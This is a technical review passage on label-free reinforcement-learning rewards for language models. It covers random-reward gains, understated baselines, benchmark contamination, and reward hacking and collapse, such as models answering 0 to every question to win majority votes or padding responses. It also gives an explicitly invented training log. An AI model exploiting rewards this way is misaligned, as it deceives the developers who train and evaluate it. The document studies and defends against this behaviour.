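Majority voting nearly matched supervised training by the usual measure, but random rewards alone achieved 74% of the supervised gain. Majority voting closed 5.7 of the 7.7 points between the random-reward and supervised scores (74%), and 3.0 of the 5.0 points between the score from rewarding incorrect answers and the supervised score (60%). The vote still seems to help, but it accounts for far less than the full 27-point gain.

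These gains often did not appear on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the tendency of Qwen2.5-Math models to write code as part of their reasoning without running it. The share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

They argue that GRPO's clipping reinforces such habits. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the update can raise a token's probability from 0.9 to 1, because the upper limit would be 1.08, but stops lowering that probability at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but for likely tokens, clipping restrains more of the downward pushes than the upward ones. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely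 at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, didn't.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, some found the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal. They also saw gains on some non-Qwen models, and they attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

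The effect of random rewards also depends on the input. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The model's final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A random-reward control is therefore informative only if it uses the same model and prompts as the run it is meant to check.

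### Understated baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They compared the scores the papers reported for the untrained models with Qwen's official figures and with standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had understated these scores so much that it was unclear how much training had helped. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated untrained one.

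The causes were mundane errors in some of the evaluations, which used the wrong prompt format, failed to recognise correct answers, sampled at a poor temperature or cut responses off too early. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can also help a base model follow the format. RL fixes many of these problems as a side effect, so the improvement looks like better reasoning.

Part of the comparison favours the critics, because Qwen's official scores use worked examples and many of the RL papers' scores don't. Chandak and colleagues concede this, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the gain from adding worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training. That is the right standard for a claim about reasoning, though a developer who only needs a model that works without worked examples could reasonably accept a lower one.

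Reported scores for the same model can vary considerably between evaluations. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 is about 43% in the work of Shafayat and colleagues and 51.4% in the RLSC paper. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, describes a prompt that raised this model's accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, only 2 points less than the gain from random rewards.

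In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. They recommend testing RL methods on several model families. The baseline critique therefore weakens their evidence that models learn anything from random rewards, but it supports their warning about Qwen.

Turning on thinking can also improve a model's score more than training does. Sick and colleagues' training raised the E2B model's MMLU score from 37.5% to 47.7% with thinking off. The untrained model scores 69.9% with thinking on, but its responses are longer. Gains with thinking off are useful where speed matters, but they may consist largely of abilities that the model already shows with thinking on.

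### Test problems seen in pre-training

A model may also have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that had not leaked into the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

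Memorised problems make a label-free reward look better than it is, because almost any training that gets the model to recall a known answer will raise the score. They can also make a majority vote more accurate than it would be on new problems.

Wilson and colleagues found only one exact match between MATH-500 and their 29,000 RL training problems, but Qwen3 could still have seen the test problems in pre-training. The training problems in *Exploration vs Exploitation* don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so memorised training answers are a less likely explanation for its results. The paper also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because of similarities between the training and test parts of the MATH dataset.

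A better safeguard is to use problems written after the model's release or generated specifically for the test. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. A program can generate new puzzles at a chosen difficulty, each with a definite solution.

Even without leaks, a benchmark may fail to show that one reward is better than another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that models trained with RL on a benchmark's training problems scored nearly as well as models trained with RL on its test problems. If training on the test problems adds so little, a tie between two methods on that benchmark is weak evidence that they are equally good.

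### Instruction-tuned models

Most of the large gains come from base models. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested rewards based on entropy and self-certainty and found that base models improved early in training, sometimes as much as models trained with correct answers, but later fell below their starting scores. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse. This fits the baseline critique, since an instruction-tuned model already follows the answer format and has less to gain from learning it.

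Wilson and colleagues found another possible cause for Intuitor. After they controlled for response length, the cosine similarity between its update and the correct-answer update was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models. The comparison can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of model family. In training, Intuitor still closed 90% of the gap on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but training with correct answers had added only 4.2 points there.

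Supervision can also add little at this stage. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, U-OPSD raised the average score from 67.0 to 68.8, while OPSD with correct solutions raised it only to 67.1. Expressing U-OPSD's gain as a share of the supervised gain would give almost 1,800%, which is meaningless because the supervised gain is only 0.1 points. For such models, researchers should report the gains themselves, with their margins of error.

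### Results by type of task

Checkable tasks have definite answers, so both the supervised reward and the final test can be accurate. Even on these tasks, a majority vote can go wrong when answers are hard to compare. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model ended up giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions, including one where its own reasoning had reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams.

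In open-ended tasks, the supervised model usually learns from a limited set of human preferences or examples, and another model often judges the result. The share of the gap that a label-free reward closes can depend heavily on which models the judge compares. CME closed 79% of the gap to DPO when AI judges compared each model with a fourth one, but only 35% when they compared it directly with the DPO version, counting an even split as a match. Few studies of open-ended tasks include a random-reward control, though Gorbett and Shirazi tested a randomly initialised verifier, which comes close to one.

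The shares below come from different models, tests and supervised methods, so they don't rank the rewards.

| Type | Task | Label-free method | Supervised comparison | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Mathematics | SRT, four models | RL on correct answers | 55–100% |
| Checkable | Mathematics | Intuitor, six models | RL on correct answers | 76–111% |
| Checkable | Mathematics | U-OPSD, Qwen3 without thinking | OPSD | 127–160% |
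| Checkable | Grade-school mathematics | RLME | RL on correct answers | Close to 100%, before collapse in longer training |
| Checkable | Multiple choice and grade-school mathematics | U-OPSD, Gemma 4 | OPSD | 45–76% |
| Checkable | Multiple choice and grade-school mathematics | OPST, Gemma 4 | OPSD | 74–118% |
| Open-ended | News summaries, word overlap | Summary Loop | GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 92% |
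| Open-ended | Questions and instructions, human ratings | CAGSR | Preferences on 1,000 prompts | 63% |
| Open-ended | Support dialogues, human ratings | Extended CAGSR | Preferences on 1,000 examples | 67% |
| Open-ended | Instructions, AI judges | CME | DPO | 35% or 79% |
| Open-ended | General assistant, scored by a reward model | Internal Coherence Maximization | Production human labels | About equal scores, no untrained baseline |

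## Detecting and limiting reward hacking and collapse

Comparisons between label-free and supervised training depend on when the runs stop. A model trained with a label-free reward can match a supervised one after 100 steps and be useless after 300, even though its reward rises throughout.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a computed reward hackable if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises it while lowering the true reward:

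$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected computed reward and $J_2$ is the expected true reward.

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned. A computed reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A computed reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always makes the same choices, but not if it can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, gets 0.9 from both the computed and the true reward. One that cleans the attic 80% of the time and always cleans the kitchen gets a lower computed reward, 0.8, but a higher true reward, 1.8.

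Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, a non-constant reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change this. The theorem assumes a fixed reward function, so it doesn't strictly cover rewards that change with the policy, such as a majority vote. But those are easy to hack too, since a model that answers 0 to every question gets the highest possible majority-vote reward.

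A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that exploit it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Stopping training early limits the amount of optimisation.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a policy as reward hacking if training on the computed reward has left its true reward below that of the starting policy. Developers can measure this threshold, but it is lenient. A model whose accuracy climbs from 30% to 40% and then drops to 33% has lost most of its gain, yet it would not count as reward hacking.

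Labels for some training prompts and some new ones help to tell hacking apart from two other effects:

| Effect | Computed reward | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening towards correct answers | Rises | Rises | Usually rises |
| Ordinary overfitting | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Flat or falls | Usually flat or falls |

Sharpening and hacking overlap when a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong. Hacking can also move the model towards an answer it rarely gave at first.

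### The cheapest way to raise each score

| Signal | Cheapest way to raise it without better text | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Attention coverage | Put all the attention on one important word | The response neglects the rest of the prompt |
| Focus | Spiky attention: look at a single token at each step | Attention entropy near 0, with little change in the text |
| Focus | Irrelevant attention: look at a start marker or a word like "of" | High focus with low coverage |
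| Repetition penalty | Reword the same point, or write very little | Few repeated n-grams, but sentences with the same meaning, or very short responses |
| Token entropy, average log-probability | Add predictable text | Long responses that loop |
| Sequence probability | Stop early | Ever shorter responses |
| Self-certainty | Append easy material | An already solved problem after the answer |
| Majority vote | Give one answer to every question | Unrelated prompts end in the same answer |
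| An evaluator's verdict | Use phrases that the evaluator accepts | Formulaic claims that the answer is correct |

The attention tricks and reworded repetition are predictions from the formulas. Researchers have seen the others in training.

Reworded repetition is the hardest kind for CAGSR to catch. "Oslo is far from Paris" and "The distance between Paris and Oslo is large" share no three-word sequence, so a penalty on repeated 3-grams wouldn't count the second sentence as a repeat. Such repetition doesn't lower coverage or focus either. A developer could detect it by comparing embeddings of the sentences within each response.

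A model can exploit a majority-vote reward while its reasoning stays intact. The science model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* had reached this state by step 846, answering 0 to unrelated questions and earning the full reward each time. *Co-rewarding* describes the same behaviour in mathematics, also with 0 as the answer.

### Early gains followed by collapse

He and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k with a majority-vote reward and, for comparison, with a ground-truth reward. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, sampling 32 answers per problem.

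Early in training, the majority-vote reward worked as well as the ground-truth reward on all three tests, and sometimes better. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose computed reward equals the ground-truth reward, fell too.

Part of that fall is automatic, because the "lucky hits" disappear as the rollouts converge. If a model never solves a problem and its most common wrong answer grows from 20% to 100% of rollouts, reward accuracy drops from 80% to zero even though the model is no worse at the problem. Developers should therefore track the model's accuracy as well as reward accuracy.

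He et al. then tuned four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, training collapsed around step 1,000, after about four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of intrinsic rewards, which is too strong as a universal claim because some of their own runs stayed stable. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training.

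### Three failure patterns and their formulas

The five rewards failed in three different ways, and the formulas explain most of the difference.

**Ever shorter answers.** When the reward is the probability of the whole sequence, an extra token can never raise it, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, cutting 20 of them makes the reward about eight times as large. With this reward, responses became too short to be useful.

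**Repetitive padding.** Token entropy and average log-probability are averages over the response. If $n$ tokens have an average score of $s$, adding $m$ tokens with an average score of $c$ gives

$$\frac{ns + mc}{n+m}$$

which is higher than $s$ whenever $c$ is higher than $s$. Loops are easy to predict, so they raise the average, just as they can under cross-model entropy.

He et al. suggest normalising sequence probability by length, for example with the geometric mean. But the geometric mean ranks responses in the same order as the average log-probability, which led to padding when they used it as a reward. This change would probably replace the original failure with padding.

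Majority voting and self-certainty got worse more slowly. A vote depends only on the final answer, so shortening or padding the reasoning earns no reward directly. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, that problem also stops contributing to GRPO's updates. Self-certainty's slow decline is harder to explain from its formula, because it is also an average over tokens and a policy can raise it with easy text. He and colleagues suggest that comparing each prediction with a uniform distribution makes self-certainty less aggressive. It was the most stable of the five rewards when settings changed, but it also brought little improvement.

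CAGSR's attention terms are also averages, so its most likely failure is padding that keeps attention concentrated on important words. He et al. group attention rewards with confidence rewards but didn't test any attention rewards.

### What the training settings changed

With majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the settings had these effects:

| Setting | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Fast sharpening, unstable vote accuracy |
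| | 1.0 | Steady early gains, later decline |
| | 1.2 | Stable for longer, but a lower peak |
| Mini-batch size | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| | 16 or 32 | More stable |
| | 64 | Most stable |
| Rollouts per problem | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 4 or 8 | No collapse in one pass through the data |
| KL penalty | Weight of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, noisier training |

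**Temperature.** Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed training on a single problem and found that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does. This fits the results in the table, where a temperature of 1.2 considerably delayed collapse for the entropy and probability rewards. With self-certainty, the same temperature kept the model exploring without settling on good answers.

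**Mini-batch size.** At each step, the program collects rollouts for 64 problems, divides them into mini-batches, and makes one update per mini-batch. With a mini-batch size of 1, the last update uses responses and rewards from a policy that is 63 updates old. He et al. attribute the rapid collapse to these outdated rewards. However, 20 steps at this setting amount to 1,280 updates, compared with 20 at a mini-batch size of 64, so some of the difference may come from training more per step.

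**Rollouts.** More rollouts make the vote more reliable but also speed up collapse. A likely reason is that with few rollouts the runner-up often wins the vote, so the updates partly cancel, while with many rollouts the same answer wins nearly every time, right or wrong. He and colleagues instead point out that each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, but this factor doesn't depend on the number of rollouts.

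**KL penalty.** The penalty in the experiment was too weak to stop sharpening. Suppose a model gives the majority answer 40% of the time, and a developer wants a KL penalty against the frozen reference to keep that share from rising above 90%. The required weight satisfies $e^{1/\beta} = 9/(0.4/0.6) = 13.5$, so $\beta$ is about 0.38, or 77 times the weight in the experiment. A penalty that strong would also limit sharpening towards correct answers.

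GRPO's normalisation weakens the KL penalty further because it divides the advantages, but not the KL term, by the standard deviation of the rewards. Hwang and Hwang cite Vojnovic and Yun's result that this makes the penalty's effective weight proportional to the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the rollouts agree and about 0.1 when 99% do, so the penalty is weakest when the model is close to collapse.

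### Why small training sets stayed stable

He and colleagues also trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so it went through the smallest set 600 times or the largest about once. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Across three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

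With 32 training problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1 while accuracy on those problems stayed high. The model also changed less than it did with 512 problems. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half as large. The researchers suggest that training on a small set leads to local memorisation, whereas training on a large one changes the model's general behaviour.

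In one test, a model was trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority vote was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. Training on AMC 2023's 40 problems was also stable. These results favour test-time training on a small set, although a run of 600 steps can't rule out a later collapse.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation. Problems share the model's parameters, so some changes push every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for 0. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them for problem $i$ are

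$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ is the preference specific to problem $i$, $v$ is the shared preference, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared preference affects each problem. With $N$ problems, each one appears in only $1/N$ of the training, so its own preference settles $N$ times more slowly. Training on any problem updates the shared preference, so its growth doesn't slow down. A larger training set therefore gives the shared preference more time to become dominant before the problem-specific preferences settle.

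In simulations, collapse began when $\lambda^2 N G$ exceeded about 2.6, where $G$ is smaller for models that start out more confident. If the model starts with 62% of its probability on one answer to each problem, $G$ is about 0.51, and collapse begins above about 500 problems for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 130 for $\lambda = 0.2$. These figures only illustrate the formula, because $\lambda$ is unknown in a real model. If the starting confidence is above about 79%, small shared preferences disappear in the simplified model, regardless of the number of problems.

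Ding also trained a small transformer, in which removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions made before training were poorly calibrated and no more accurate than always predicting that a run would collapse. The theory explains the pattern well, but developers can't yet use it to determine a safe number of problems.

The difficulty of the training problems matters as well as their number. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. This delayed hacking enough for the model to keep improving over three passes, and it performed comparably to a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. Ding's theory predicts that easy problems delay hacking, because a model is more confident on them. A developer can find such problems without labels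 by picking those where the model's samples agree most. A third of DAPO is still thousands of problems, far more than 512, so there is no universal limit on the number of problems.

### What the Model Collapse Step predicts

He and colleagues turned collapse into a test for choosing a base model. The Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. They compared it with how much each model gained on AIME 2024 from ordinary RL with correct answers:

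| Model | Collapse step | Gain from RL with correct answers (points) | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Models that collapsed at a later step gained more from supervised RL. The collapse step has a rank correlation of 0.99 with that gain, compared with 0.85 for the pass@k measure. This evidence is promising but not conclusive, because it comes from only seven models, five from one family.

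The effect of model size is unclear. In the table, the larger model lasts longer in both the Qwen2.5 and the Qwen3 general-purpose pairs. Elsewhere, however, He and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B lasts longer than Qwen3-4B.

The test requires correct answers, although it is described as needing no labels, because reward accuracy compares each computed reward with the true one. It also isn't a useful stopping rule. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only when almost every rollout agrees with the majority and is wrong, and by then the model has already collapsed.

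The test takes less compute than full RL. With a mini-batch size of 1, the seven models took 662 steps in total to collapse, and the researchers calculate that full RL generates 5.6 times as many tokens. This figure assumes 32 problems per step. With their default of 64, it would be 2.8.

### What to log and when to stop

A developer can log most of the useful quantities without labels:

- the average reward, both in total and for each term separately
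- the median response length and the share of responses that reach the length limit
- the repeated n-gram fraction and the similarity between sentences
- the entropy of the next-token predictions
- the share of different prompts that end in the same final answer
- for attention rewards, the attention entropy, the most-attended token, and the score of a fixed set of old responses

Some of these signs are ambiguous. *Co-rewarding* treats a reward that quickly reaches its maximum as a sign of hacking, since the ground-truth reward rose gradually in the same experiments. But the reward also rose quickly in the stable runs with 32 problems. Entropy falls during both useful sharpening and collapse.

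A developer can detect reward hacking with an audit set, a small set of prompts whose labels are never used in the reward. About 200 prompts is a reasonable start. Taking half from the training prompts and half from new ones lets the developer tell hacking from overfitting. For open-ended tasks, people can compare responses from the current and starting models without knowing which model wrote which. The final evaluation needs different prompts, because choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score inflates that score.

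The developer should choose the stopping rule before training. One possible rule is to stop when audit accuracy falls at least 5 points below its best value and return to the best checkpoint. Audits also have to be frequent enough to catch a collapse in time. An audit every 50 steps would have been too late for the run that collapsed within 20 steps.

### A worked training log

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems with a majority-vote reward and uses the rule above. The developer audits the model every 50 steps, with one sampled answer to each of 200 problems. All the figures are invented:

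| Step | Reward | Audit accuracy | Median length (tokens) | Token entropy | Prompts with the same final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 30.0% | 620 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.54 | 36.0% | 600 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 40.0% | 590 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 150 | 0.72 | 38.5% | 585 | 0.48 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.84 | 33.0% | 580 | 0.33 | 14% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 21.0% | 575 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 6.0% | 570 | 0.07 | 81% |

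The reward rises at every audit, so step 300 looks best by reward alone, but audit accuracy peaks at step 100. At step 150 accuracy is 1.5 points lower, which could easily be noise. At step 200 it is 7 points below the peak, and the rule stops the run.

The developer can check whether this fall is real by comparing results on the same problems at both steps. Suppose 22 problems went from right to wrong between steps 100 and 200, and 8 went from wrong to right. The net loss is 14 problems, or 7 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{22+8}/200$, or 2.7 points. A fall of 2.6 standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

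The developer then looks for the cause. Suppose accuracy fell from 42% to 35% on the audit problems that are also in the training set, and from 38% to 31% on the new ones. Ordinary overfitting would have raised accuracy on the training problems. Response length has barely changed, which rules out severe padding or shortening. But the responses to 14% of the prompts now end in the same answer, compared with 3% at step 100, so the developer should read those responses first.

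The run would have crossed the other thresholds later. Accuracy doesn't fall below the starting model's 30% until step 250. Even at step 300, reward accuracy on prompts like these would be about 7%, so the run wouldn't have reached its Model Collapse Step.

If the run had continued to step 300 with no audit set, the last column would have been the clearest warning. That column can't detect every collapse, though. Ding added a reward for variety in the answers across a batch, which held back the move towards a single answer, but the small transformer then collapsed in another way and lost accuracy.

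### Safeguards during training

Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to hack. Several other safeguards try to, with varying amounts of evidence behind them.

There is some evidence that entropy floors and exploration bonuses preserve variety, but much less that they preserve accuracy. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but it lowered pass@1. They also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change how the answers rank by probability, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

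The analysis puts the minimum weight for the bonus at $1/\log(G-1)$ for groups of $G$ samples, or about 0.51 for eight samples and 0.24 for 64, if the program adds the bonus before GRPO's normalisation. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the weight must be two to three times as large. Collapse is also easier to prevent than to undo. A related method pulls the policy towards uniform probabilities. With ten possible answers and groups of 16, its weight must exceed 0.36 to keep an evenly spread policy from collapsing and 0.77 to reverse a collapse. Developers should therefore use exploration from the start.

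CAGSR's entropy floor applies to attention instead of answers, and its only published ablation found no clear effect.

**Hiding the final answer from the update.** *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes collapse under voting to a shortcut where the model learns to change the few tokens of its final answer without improving its reasoning. Its method excludes those tokens from the update and rewards each response according to how common its answer is. In test-time training, this avoided collapse and scored 4.24 points higher than majority voting. The method suits cases where correct reasoning ended in 0, but can't help when the reasoning itself is wrong.

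*JURY-RL* (2026) takes the majority answer as a candidate and rewards it only if it passes a proof check. This should keep popular wrong answers from being rewarded wherever such proofs are possible. The method also needs a fallback for failed checks, because rewarding the majority anyway could reinforce wrong answers again, while giving every response 0 would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from.

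Freezing the scorer keeps the reward from changing as the policy changes, though results have been mixed. It worked for the Summary Loop when combined with rules against specific tricks, but it made self-certainty easier to hack. Adding frozen evaluators from other model families did not keep RLME from failing in long runs. Freezing the labels can also fail. When He and colleagues trained on fixed majority votes, test accuracy fell to zero. Nobody seems to have tested a frozen attention scorer for CAGSR.

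**Sparse ground-truth rewards.** Known answers for a small share of prompts can help, but no particular share is reliably enough. Having them for 1% of prompts largely sufficed for RLME, but 10% didn't protect a process reward model. Developers should keep these prompts out of the audit set, because a model can improve on them while getting worse on the rest.
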